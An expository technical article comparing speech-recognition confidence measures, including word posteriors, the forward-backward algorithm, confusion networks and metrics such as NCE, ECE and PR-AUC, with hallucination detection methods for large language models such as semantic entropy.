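# Lessons from speech recognition confidence measures for detecting language model hallucinations

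## Wrong words, false answers and how their detectors are scored

Speech recognisers, the computer systems that convert spoken language into text, make mistakes, so since the 1990s researchers have attached confidence measures to their output. A confidence measure is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a word or sentence is to be right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related problem with hallucinations, meaning fluent text that is false or that the input does not support. Researchers now try to detect these with similarly designed scores. The speech research on which scores worked, and where they failed, may help predict how hallucination detectors will behave.

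### From a recording or a question to text

A recogniser cuts a recording into short frames, measures the sound in each frame and searches for the sequence of words that fits best, which researchers call a hypothesis. In the systems of the 1990s and 2000s, one model scored how well the sounds matched each candidate word and another scored how plausible each sequence of words was. The search combined the two scores and could keep the sequences that scored nearly as well in a word graph, a compact network of alternative words.

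Newer "end-to-end" recognisers use one neural network for the whole job. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a common design. An encoder turns the frames into a list of vectors. At each step, an attention mechanism picks out the relevant part of the recording. A decoder combines this with the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). These are called softmax probabilities, after the function that makes them add up to 1. A search keeps the few best partial transcripts at each step and ends with a ranked list of hypotheses.

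Take away the audio and much the same loop describes a language model. It too produces one token at a time, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, explain, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Both systems compute

$$P(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the next token and $x$ is the recording in one case and the prompt in the other. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole output. The product shrinks with length: a twenty-token answer in which every token has probability 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.36. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

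Nothing in this loop compares the result with what the speaker said or with the facts. A softmax probability measures how strongly the network favours one token over the others, which may not track the chance that the token is right. A wrong word also looks the same as a right one on the page. These systems therefore need a confidence score. With a usable one, a telephone dialogue system can ask the caller to repeat an unclear request, and a developer can pick out automatic transcripts good enough to train on. A chatbot's operator can send doubtful answers to a person or a search engine for checking.

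### Unfaithful to the input, or false from memory

Kang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two groups. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from material the model was given, such as a document to summarise. This group also includes ignored instructions and faulty logic. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or invent things that do not exist, typically when a model answers from what it learned in training.

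Hallucinations in the first group either contradict a source or go beyond it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In their example, the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference text. An answer that names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 goes beyond the text if it doesn't give that date.

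Recognition errors resemble faithfulness hallucinations because the recording contains everything the recogniser should write, just as a document contains everything its summary should say. Researchers find the errors by aligning the recogniser's output with a human transcript and labelling each output word 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the speaker said "A B C D" and the recogniser wrote "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. The wrong word is a substitution, and it corresponds to a summary that changes a name or a date. A recogniser can also insert a word that nobody spoke, much as a summary can add a claim that is not in the document. When the recogniser drops a word, the output has no word to score, and Li and colleagues' confidence scores do not cover these deletions.

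A false answer from memory is less like a wrong word in speech recognition, because the prompt contains the question but no evidence, so the answer can only be checked against outside facts. This difference matters when applying lessons from speech recognition, because much of the work on hallucination detection uses such questions. Two of the three datasets in Kang and colleagues' experiments consist of trivia questions and requests for biographies.

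Hallucination detectors are also trained and tested on noisier labels than speech confidence measures are. An inserted word in a transcript is always an error, but an unsupported addition to a summary may well be true. Because an answer can be worded correctly in many ways, while a transcript has essentially one correct wording, comparing strings marks some good answers as wrong. Researchers often use another language model to judge correctness instead, which handles paraphrase better but introduces that model's own biases.

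### How often current models guess

False answers from memory remain common in the strongest models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that benchmarks AI models, covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate" as follows:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

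The denominator leaves out the questions that a model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right. For the rest, it mostly declined to answer or gave a partial answer.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can fall quickly. On an earlier version of the test, it dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But progress isn't steady, since Carbon got 10 percentage points more of the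 questions right than Argon did but guessed more often when it failed.

These rates overstate how often users get false answers. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, so it answered a little under 5% of all questions wrongly. Opus 5.5's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 48. Together with its 50% rate, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Setting partial answers aside, roughly 7% of the answers Carbon gave were false, against about 21% for Opus 5.5. This difference affects how a hallucination detector's results on the two models should be read.

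### Two ways to compute a confidence

The current definition of a word's confidence comes from two 1997 papers. *Neural Network Based Measures of Confidence* (Weintraub et al., 1997) defined it as the probability that the word is correct, given a set of observations about it. *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (Gillick, Ito and Young, 1997) used the same interpretation. The definition doesn't specify how to estimate this probability, and researchers have done so in two ways.

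A posterior-based measure uses the system's own probabilities over alternative outputs and needs no training on labelled errors. The simplest example is the softmax probability of a token. If a recogniser gives "four" a probability of 0.55 and "for" 0.43, the small gap suggests that the word is uncertain.

A trained estimator is a separate model that learns from examples of right and wrong outputs to predict whether a new output is right. Gillick, Ito and Young built an early one by combining several predictor scores in a generalised linear model, a form of regression. Later estimators are neural networks that use the recogniser's internal state as input. Similar estimators for language models include probes, which are small models that use the language model's internal activations.

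Kang and colleagues divide hallucination detectors in nearly the same way, into "unsupervised" and "supervised" methods. However, their unsupervised group also includes methods that ask a language model to rate its own answer, and that rating doesn't come from the probabilities of alternatives. Kang and colleagues expect supervised detectors to be more accurate on data like their training data, and unsupervised ones to be generally more robust under distribution shift, where the data a system is applied to differ from the data used to build it. Speech researchers encountered the same trade-off, and how far it holds is an empirical question.

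### Calibration and ranking

A confidence measure can be good in two senses. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Of the words given a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Ranking is how well the measure scores wrong outputs below right ones, whatever the absolute values.

Suppose a recogniser outputs ten words and eight are right. A measure that gives every word a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on these words but useless for finding the two errors. A measure that gives each right word 0.45 and each wrong word 0.2 ranks them perfectly, since a threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would conclude that all ten words were probably wrong.

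Normalised cross-entropy, or NCE, has long been a standard score in speech recognition. It compares the confidences with the crude strategy of always stating the average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{NCE} = \frac{H(c) - H(c,p)}{H(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the list of labels, 1 for a right word and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the list of confidences. $H(c,p)$ is the average penalty, where the penalty is $-\ln p$ for a right word and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. $H(c)$ is the penalty for the crude strategy. Perfect confidences give an NCE of 1, the crude strategy gives 0, and anything worse than it gives a negative number.

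Let each of the eight right words have a confidence of 0.9 and each of the two wrong words 0.4. The crude strategy costs

$$H(c) = -0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.500$$

Each right word costs $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ and each wrong word costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.511$, so

$$H(c,p) \approx 0.8 \times 0.105 + 0.2 \times 0.511 \approx 0.186$$

and NCE is $(0.500 - 0.186)/0.500$, or about 0.63. Next, raise the confidence of one wrong word from 0.4 to 0.99 and leave the other nine alone. The cost of that word jumps from 0.511 to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.605$. The average penalty rises to 0.596 and NCE falls to about −0.19. A single confident mistake has made the measure worse than no measure at all.

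A wrong word with a confidence of exactly 1 would incur an infinite penalty. The scoring software of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, avoids this by replacing 1 with 0.9999999 and 0 with 0.0000001. Even so, one wrong word at full confidence would lower the NCE of the ten-word example to about −2.5. It is therefore worth checking whether a negative NCE reflects a measure that is poor throughout or large penalties on a few words.

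Expected calibration error (ECE) is a less severe measure. It sorts the outputs into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size, so a lower score is better. In the original example, the right words have a gap of 0.1 and the wrong words a gap of 0.4, so ECE is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.

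Grouping words by confidence can hide an overconfident error. With ten groups of equal width, the wrong word at 0.99 lands in the same group as the eight right words at 0.9. That group has an accuracy of 89% and an average confidence of 0.91, so it appears well calibrated. ECE improves to about 0.06, even though the same change made NCE much worse, because the one overconfident word offsets the eight slightly underconfident ones.

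The remaining metrics measure only ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking. In the ten-word example, AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5 after the change because one of the two wrong words now scores above every right word.

A detector raises an alarm when an output's score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold causes more false alarms on correct outputs but misses fewer wrong ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. Random scores give an EER of 50%.

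### Why error rates distort the precision-recall area

PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. If the aim is to find hallucinations, precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. Each detection threshold gives one pair of values, and the pairs trace the curve.

A detector with random scores flags a random sample of the outputs at any threshold. If 3% of all outputs are hallucinated, then about 3% of the flagged outputs are too, so precision stays at 0.03 at every level of recall and the PR-AUC is 0.03. If 20% are hallucinated, the same detector gets 0.20. A PR-AUC of 0.25 would be about eight times chance in the first case and 1.25 times chance in the second.

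The precision of real detectors also rises with the share of answers that are hallucinations. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If 300 of 10,000 answers are hallucinations, it flags 240 of them and 970 correct answers, for a precision of 0.20. If 2,000 are hallucinations, it flags 1,600 of them and 800 correct answers, for a precision of 0.67. The detector is equally good at telling true from false in both cases, and its AUROC and EER would be the same because they are based on rates measured separately for right and wrong outputs.

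The effect appears in speech data. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used softmax probabilities to score whole utterances on several test sets. They counted correct utterances as positives, so the chance level is the share of utterances with no errors.

| Test set | Chance PR-AUC | PR-AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
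| LibriSpeech, harder audiobook recordings | 0.55 | 0.68 | 38.6% |
| TED-LIUM, recorded talks | 0.28 | 0.34 | 47.7% |
| Switchboard, telephone calls | 0.17 | 0.35 | 36.6% |

The scores have about the same low PR-AUC on talks and telephone calls, but this is barely above chance on the talks and twice chance on the calls. The EER is also better on the calls. From audiobooks to telephone calls, PR-AUC falls by half while the EER improves slightly.

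Even a comparison on one test set can mislead if the recogniser changes. Li and colleagues gave their recogniser extra training on unlabelled recordings that included telephone speech, which cut its word error rate on Switchboard from 28.3% to 24.2%. The word-level PR-AUC of their trained estimator rose from 0.9645 to 0.9680, but its EER got slightly worse, from 18.6% to 19.0%. They attributed the disagreement to the EER reflecting only one threshold. But when correct words are the positives, a larger share of them raises PR-AUC even if the ranking is no better, so the small gain is weak evidence that the ranking improved. PR-AUC is safe for comparing two detectors on the same set of outputs, but it should be reported with the chance level when the datasets or systems differ.

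## Word posteriors from a recogniser's own alternatives

In 1997 several groups trained small models to combine clues that a recogniser had got a word wrong. The best clue in most of their experiments was whether the recogniser's other hypotheses contained the same word. By 2001 researchers had turned this clue into a probability, the word posterior, which needed almost no training.

### The feature combinations of 1997

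In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (1997), Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues computed 13 features for each word their recogniser output on the Switchboard telephone calls. Five compared how well the sound fitted the word with how well it fitted a looser, general-purpose sound model. Four came from the model of plausible word sequences. One was the number of speech sounds in the word, because short words are wrong more often. The other three came from an N-best list, which is the recogniser's N highest-scoring hypotheses. For these, the researchers added up the probabilities of the hypotheses that contained the word and divided by the total for the list.

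A neural network trained on about 20,500 labelled words converted the features into a confidence for each word. Conversational speech was hard for the recognisers of the time, and 48.89% of the roughly 2,400 test words were wrong. Accepting every word would therefore misjudge nearly half of them, whereas applying a threshold of 0.5 to the network's confidences misjudged 27.70%. The confidences were also well calibrated and covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

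One of the N-best features, used alone, reduced the error to 31.38%, about five-sixths of the improvement from using all the features. No other single feature reduced it below 34.73%. When Weintraub and colleagues retrained the network without that N-best feature, the error rose from 27.70% to 29.55%. Leaving out any other feature raised it to 28.16% at most, a difference of about 11 words on this small test set, so the order of the minor features means little.

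Gillick and colleagues used a cruder version of the same clue, an "N-best score" equal to the share of the top 100 hypotheses that had the word in the same place, with every hypothesis counted equally. Their regression combined this score with the word's duration, its language model score, its acoustic fit and the number of candidates still active in the search. The N-best score tended to be the most informative of the five. They reported the average probability that their model assigned to the true labels, which converts to the NCE values below.

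| Test data | Words right | NCE | Weight on N-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin telephone calls | 38.8% | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Spanish telephone calls | 44.0% | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| English telephone calls | 65.7% | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| English newspaper text, read aloud | 87.6% | 0.29 | 4.9 |

The weight on agreement among hypotheses differed between corpora. With the other predictors held fixed, going from appearing in none of the hypotheses to appearing in all of them multiplies a word's odds of being right by about 6 on the Spanish calls and about 130 on the newspaper text. A model fitted to the newspaper text would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of agreement on the Spanish calls. More agreement raised the odds in all four corpora, whereas the effect of word duration was less consistent. Words that lasted longer were more likely to be right in English but less likely in Mandarin, which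 Gillick and colleagues found puzzling.

Their confidences also helped identify speakers whose speech the recogniser transcribed poorly. Within each corpus, a speaker's average confidence correlated with the recogniser's accuracy on that speaker, with coefficients from 0.82 to 0.89.

### Why a recogniser's score is not a probability

Given a recording $x$, a recogniser of this period looked for the word sequence $W$ with the highest posterior probability. Bayes' rule gives this as

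$$P(W \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid W)\,P(W)}{p(x)}$$

The acoustic model, which models sounds, supplies $p(x \mid W)$, and the language model, which models word sequences, supplies $P(W)$. The denominator $p(x)$ is the total probability of the recording across all possible word sequences. It is the same for every hypothesis about one recording, so the search can leave it out without changing which hypothesis scores highest.

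The remaining score can rank hypotheses for one recording, but it doesn't show how likely the top hypothesis is to be right. It changes with the length of the recording, the microphone and the background noise, so a good score on one recording may be a poor one on another. The acoustic features of 1997 partly corrected for this by dividing a word's acoustic score by that of a looser sound model, which serves as a rough substitute for $p(x)$ over the few frames that the word covers.

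In 2001 Frank Wessel, Ralf Schlüter, Klaus Macherey and Hermann Ney of RWTH Aachen, a German university, published *Confidence Measures for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*. They estimated the denominator from the recogniser's own alternatives, by adding up the scores of all paths through the word graph. Each link in the graph is one candidate word with a start time and an end time, and each path from the beginning to the end of the graph is one hypothesis. The posterior of a link $a$ is the share of the total that belongs to paths through it:

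$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{paths through } a} \text{score of path}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} \text{score of path}}$$

### Adding up the paths

Listing every path is impractical. A graph with two candidates in each of ten places has 1,024 paths, and one with thirty places has more than a billion. The forward-backward algorithm computes the same sums in two passes over the links.

The forward pass starts at the beginning of the graph. For each link it computes $F(a)$, the total score of all partial paths that lead up to the link, including the link itself. Where paths meet, the algorithm adds their totals and carries a single number onwards. The backward pass does the same from the end of the graph and gives $B(a)$, the total for all partial paths from the link to the end. If $s(a)$ is the link's own score and $Z$ is the total for the whole graph, then

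$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{F(a)\,B(a)}{s(a)\,Z}$$

The division by $s(a)$ is there because $F$ and $B$ both include the link's own score.

Suppose a caller asks a timetable service about a train, and the graph has "leave" or "leaves" in the first place, then "at", then "seven" or "eleven". The graph holds three copies of "seven" that end at slightly different times. With scores chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and a pause with a score of 1 at the end, the two passes give these results:

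| Link | $s$ | $F$ | $B$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 3 | 3 | 60 | 0.75 |
| leaves | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 |
| at | 2 | 8 | 20 | 1.00 |
| seven, first copy | 2.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| seven, second copy | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0.20 |
| seven, third copy | 1.5 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| eleven | 4 | 32 | 4 | 0.40 |

The forward total for "at" is $(3 + 1) \times 2 = 8$, and its backward total is $2 \times (2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 4) = 20$. The total for the whole graph is 80, so the posterior of "at" is $8 \times 20 / (2 \times 80) = 1$. The posteriors in each of the three places add up to 1 because every path passes through one of the candidates there.

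### Scaling the acoustic scores

With a recogniser's real scores, this calculation gives almost all of the probability to one path or a few. This kind of acoustic model scores each frame as if it were independent of its neighbours. But frames are typically a hundredth of a second apart and neighbouring ones are very similar, so the model counts much the same evidence repeatedly. Over a few seconds of speech, small differences between the paths' scores add up to enormous ones.

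If two hypotheses have the same language model score but the natural logarithms of their acoustic scores differ by 40, the higher-scoring one gets $e^{40}$ times the probability of the other, or more than $10^{17}$ times. Every word in it would then have a posterior of practically 1, including the wrong ones.

Wessel and his co-authors raised the acoustic score to a small power $\alpha$ and the language model score to a power $\beta$, so that a word $w$ with the preceding words $h$ has the score

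$$s(a) = p(x_a \mid w)^{\alpha}\; P(w \mid h)^{\beta}$$

where $x_a$ is the stretch of sound that the link covers. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.05 or 0.06 and a $\beta$ very close to 1. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 shrinks the difference of 40 to 2. The better hypothesis is then about 7.4 times as probable as the other, which gives 0.88 against 0.12. Too small an $\alpha$ causes the opposite problem, since the sound then hardly affects the result.

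Researchers can't use a recogniser's accuracy to choose the scale $\alpha$. Multiplying the logarithms of both scores by the same constant can change the posteriors from nearly even to nearly certain, but the hypotheses keep their ranks, so the output stays the same. Researchers instead choose $\alpha$ on held-out recordings with known transcripts, and they choose the threshold for rejecting words in the same way. A posterior-based measure therefore needs some labelled data, though it needs no separate model trained on errors.

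### Pooling copies of the same word

In the timetable example, "eleven" has a higher posterior than any single copy of "seven", but the three copies of "seven" together have a posterior of $0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60$. If the recogniser outputs the first copy, pooling all three raises the word's confidence from 0.25 to 0.60.

A recogniser that picks the best single path would output "leave at eleven", which scores $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$. The best path with "seven" scores only 15. After pooling, however, "eleven" has a support of 0.40, which is less than that of a competing word.

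The Aachen group tried three rules for pooling. The simplest adds the posteriors of all copies that overlap the output word in time. The sum can exceed 1, because two copies may lie on the same path. If one path with a posterior of 0.4 contains a long "no" and another with 0.6 contains "no no" over the same stretch, the sum for the long "no" is $0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6$. The second rule adds the posteriors of only the copies that cover the middle frame of the output word. Each path has just one word at any frame, so this sum can't exceed 1. The third rule computes the same kind of sum at every frame of the output word and takes the largest. Even the simplest rule gave significantly better results than unpooled posteriors on all five test corpora.

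In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke used pooling to choose words as well as to score them. Their algorithm first merges overlapping copies of the same word, starting with those that have high posteriors and overlap the most. It then groups different words that sound alike and are alternatives for the same place. The result is a confusion network, a row of slots that each contain alternative words and their posteriors. Taking the most probable word from each slot minimises the expected number of wrong words, whereas taking the best single path minimises the chance that the sentence contains any error. In the timetable example, this method would output "seven".

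A confusion network also gives a probability that the recogniser has dropped a word. When some paths have no word in a slot, Mangu and colleagues add an empty word and give it the total posterior of those paths. If the output has no word in a slot but the alternative "not" has a posterior of 0.4, the recogniser may well have dropped a negation.

### Results on five corpora

The Aachen group tested posteriors on five corpora. Three were Dutch calls to a train timetable service, German conversations about appointments, and English radio and television news. The other two were English business news read aloud, with recognisers that knew 20,000 and 64,000 words.

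The main metric was the confidence error rate, the share of output words that the confidence measure incorrectly labels as right or wrong. The baseline labels every word as right, so its error rate is the share of output words that are wrong. Posteriors from word graphs cut the baseline's rate by 19% to 35%, depending on the corpus.

These cuts are modest in absolute terms. If 15 of every 100 output words are wrong, a baseline that accepts every word misjudges 15. A cut of 19% leaves about 12 misjudged words, and a cut of 35% leaves about 10. A detector could reach 10 by catching nine of the errors, missing six and flagging four correct words. Weintraub and colleagues' network achieved a cut of 43%, but on data where nearly half of the words were wrong. Accepting every word is easy to beat on such data, so the larger cut doesn't show that the network was better.

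Word graphs also gave better posteriors than N-best lists, both on these corpora and in an earlier comparison on three corpora, *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999). Much of an N-best list is repetition. If a long sentence has ten doubtful places with two candidates each, a list of 100 hypotheses can hold fewer than a tenth of the 1,024 combinations. An unlikely but correct alternative may be left off the list, while a graph can store it as a single extra link.

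Two other measures, acoustic stability and hypothesis density, did worse than posteriors in both studies. Acoustic stability is the share of transcripts that contain the word, out of perhaps a hundred that the recogniser produces with different balances between the acoustic and language model scores. Hypothesis density is the number of links that compete during the word, on the theory that the search discards most candidates when confidence is high. Both measures count alternatives without weighting them by probability.

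Besides detection, the posteriors were useful for adapting the acoustic model to each speaker. Researchers at RWTH Aachen did this on German spontaneous speech, using only the high-confidence segments, and reported that it reduced the word error rate from 22.6% to 21.5%.

### Whether other features add anything

The Aachen group found that combining the posterior with other measures did not improve results further, though an earlier experiment had suggested that it would. In that 1997 experiment, reported in *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices*, Kemp and Schaaf tested a forward-backward probability on German appointment conversations in which 14.7% of the recogniser's output words were wrong.

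| Features used | Cut in misjudged words |
|---|---|
| Forward-backward probability alone | 18.3% |
| All features from the word graph | 24.5% |
| 11 features from outside the graph | 13.6% |
| All features | 29.9% |

Pooling may explain part of the difference. Kemp and Schaaf used the probability of a single link, so a word with many copies looked less certain than it was. Their other graph features, which included the number of competing links before, during and after the word, may have made up for some of the lost information.

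Pooling is a less convincing explanation for the increase from 24.5% to 29.9%, because that increase came from features such as word length, speaking rate and how much of the preceding context the language model could use, which contain information that a set of alternatives may lack. The Aachen group compared different ways of summarising the recogniser's alternatives, and a good summary may leave little for the others to add. Their result is therefore good evidence against combining several measures of disagreement, but weak evidence against adding information from other sources.

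### Errors that every alternative shares

In the timetable example, "at" has a posterior of 1 because all the paths contain it. If the caller actually said "leave by seven", "at" is wrong despite having the highest possible confidence. A word posterior measures disagreement among the recogniser's alternatives, so it cannot detect an error that they all share. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among a language model's sampled answers, has the same weakness.

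An example from Mangu and colleagues shows how a short list creates such errors. The speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's top two hypotheses were "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16, and "I do fine", with 0.13. If the recogniser kept only these two, the incorrect words "I" and "do" would each get a confidence of 1, while the correct word "fine" would get only $0.13 / 0.29 \approx 0.45$.

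Mangu and colleagues listed ten hypotheses, with a combined probability of 0.79. Normalising over all ten lowers the confidence of "I" to 0.43 and that of "do" to 0.37. The longer list exposes both errors, but it doesn't include "I'm". The most probable first word is now "by", at 0.57, which is also wrong.

Larger graphs help for the same reason. In *Impact of word graph density on the quality of posterior probability based confidence measures*, Fabian, Lieb and colleagues (2003) varied the density of the graphs on two German corpora of spontaneous speech. Denser graphs gave significantly better confidence scores, cutting the confidence error rate by up to 41.4%. A developer who prunes the graph to save time or memory therefore makes the confidence scores worse, even if the transcript stays the same.

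More alternatives can't help if the recogniser has no way to produce the right word. The systems of this period had fixed vocabularies, so a surname missing from the vocabulary couldn't appear in any graph. An unknown word doesn't always cause a confident error, since several known words may fit the sound about equally badly and split the probability. A confident error is more likely when the unknown word sounds very similar to a known one, particularly if the language model also gives the known word a high probability.

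Shared errors also limit how many errors a threshold can catch. If 20 of a recogniser's 100 errors have a confidence of exactly 1, a threshold can catch at most the other 80 without flagging every word. To tell those 20 from correct words, a detector needs information from outside the alternatives, such as the features Kemp and Schaaf added.

### From posteriors to usable probabilities

Even when posteriors rank words well, their values tend to be too high, because the denominator covers only the word sequences in the graph instead of every possible one. In Mangu and colleagues' example, "by" has a posterior of 0.45 when the missing hypotheses are included in the total and 0.57 when they aren't. The size of the error depends on how much the search discarded and what the discarded hypotheses contained, so no single correction suits every recogniser.

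Evermann and Woodland (2000), at Cambridge, addressed this by training a decision tree to convert word posteriors into confidence scores. A decision tree sorts words into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the posterior is above 0.9. It assigns each group a confidence based on how often the labelled training words in that group were right. On broadcast news and telephone conversations, their methods improved NCE over Cambridge's existing recognisers. Using posteriors in the search also lowered the word error rate.

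NCE rewards this kind of mapping heavily. Suppose 100 words all have a posterior of 0.99 but only 85 of them are right. Their average penalty is

$$-0.85 \ln 0.99 - 0.15 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

If a tree gives all of them a confidence of 0.85 instead, the penalty falls to

$$-0.85 \ln 0.85 - 0.15 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.42$$

The 15 errors are no easier to find than before, so a rise in NCE after such a mapping is not evidence of better error detection.

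The mapping also reduces the advantage of posteriors, since it needs examples of the recogniser's errors and may not suit speech that differs from those examples. The weights in Gillick and colleagues' regression suggest this risk, because the same level of agreement corresponded to very different odds of a word being correct in newspaper text and in telephone calls.

Later researchers relied more on trained models. Li, Ness and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation* that word posteriors were "known to have reliability issues". They trained neural networks that process a whole word graph or confusion network in both directions, so they can use the context on either side of a word. The networks scored every candidate in the graph, including words left out of the transcript. On a Cambridge recogniser from a 2016 keyword search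 competition, the networks gave significantly better confidence scores.

### Beyond the word graph

Researchers soon applied word posteriors to other kinds of generated text. Ueffing, Macherey and Ney (2003), in *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, computed them for translated words from word graphs and N-best lists, and tested them on appointment conversations and technical manuals. Pooling probability is harder in translation than in speech recognition, where two copies of a spoken word cover nearly the same stretch of a recording. Two good translations may use different words or put the same word in different places. Probability can then be split between equally correct answers, and matching identical words won't recombine it.

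End-to-end recognisers have largely replaced the older design, but some recent estimators still use the alternatives from the search. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) describes a small neural network that computes a word's confidence from five numbers: the word's score, its rank among the candidates, the total scores before and after it, and the number of tokens it contains. When a word has several tokens, the network uses the highest rank number among them, so one unlikely token is enough to mark the whole word as doubtful. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than using the average, minimum or sum.

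The forward-backward algorithm is still used, sometimes for a different purpose. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a method for asking speakers about words that a recogniser may have got wrong, runs it on a graph that allows only the single best transcript. All paths through this graph produce the same tokens and differ only in timing, so each token's posterior adds up to 1 over the recording, whether the token is right or wrong. The posteriors show which frames belong to which token, and the method uses them to gather frame-by-frame measurements into one set per token.

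## Sampled answers grouped by meaning

A language model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These wordings split the probability, so each can look doubtful even if the model gives almost no probability to any other city. Speech researchers had a milder version of this problem with copies of a word in a word graph, and solved it by adding the copies' posteriors. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the closest equivalent for language models, semantic entropy, which measures how evenly a model's answers divide between meanings.

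### Sampling, grouping and counting

Speech recognisers in the 1990s could add up the probabilities of every path in a word graph because their language models used only the last few words as context, so paths with the same recent words could merge. In a modern language model, each token depends on all the tokens before it, so answers that begin differently never merge, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead sample several answers to the same question, often ten.

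The next step is to group the answers by meaning. An entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one statement follows from another, compares two answers in both directions, with the question attached to each. Two answers share a group only if each follows from the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" implies "It launched in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these go into separate groups. The classifier needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the classifier's decisions by hand and found that it was right on 92.7% of pairs from one dataset and 95.5% from another.

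The probability of a meaning $c$ is the total probability of the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. For these, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. This version uses the share of samples in each group as $P(c \mid x)$ and performed about as well.

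Suppose the question is who won the 1954 football World Cup, and ten samples contain "West Germany" four times, "The West German team" three times and "Hungary" three times. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of

$$-0.4\ln 0.4 - 2 \times 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3:

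$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if all ten meant different things.

Semantic entropy is a single value for the whole question, whereas a pooled word posterior is specific to one word. If the chatbot shows the user "Hungary", the entropy is still 0.61, although only three of the ten samples support that answer. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, sometimes called semantic agreement, is more like the pooled posterior. It would be 0.3 for "Hungary" and 0.7 for "West Germany".

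Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. A meaning with a true probability of 0.05 will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

### From speech confidence to SelfCheckGPT

Part of this work grew out of speech recognition. Mark Gales, a speech researcher at Cambridge, co-wrote the 2018 study that trained neural networks to score the words in a word graph. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) proposed an alternative that does not need labelled errors and tested it on machine translation and on the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings.

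They began from the weaknesses of trained estimators such as Evermann and Woodland's decision tree. These estimators need a label for every token, and the alignment that produces the labels can be noisy. In translation, a correct sentence can receive wrong labels because its words are in a different order. An estimator can also fail under the same noise or change of domain as the system it checks.

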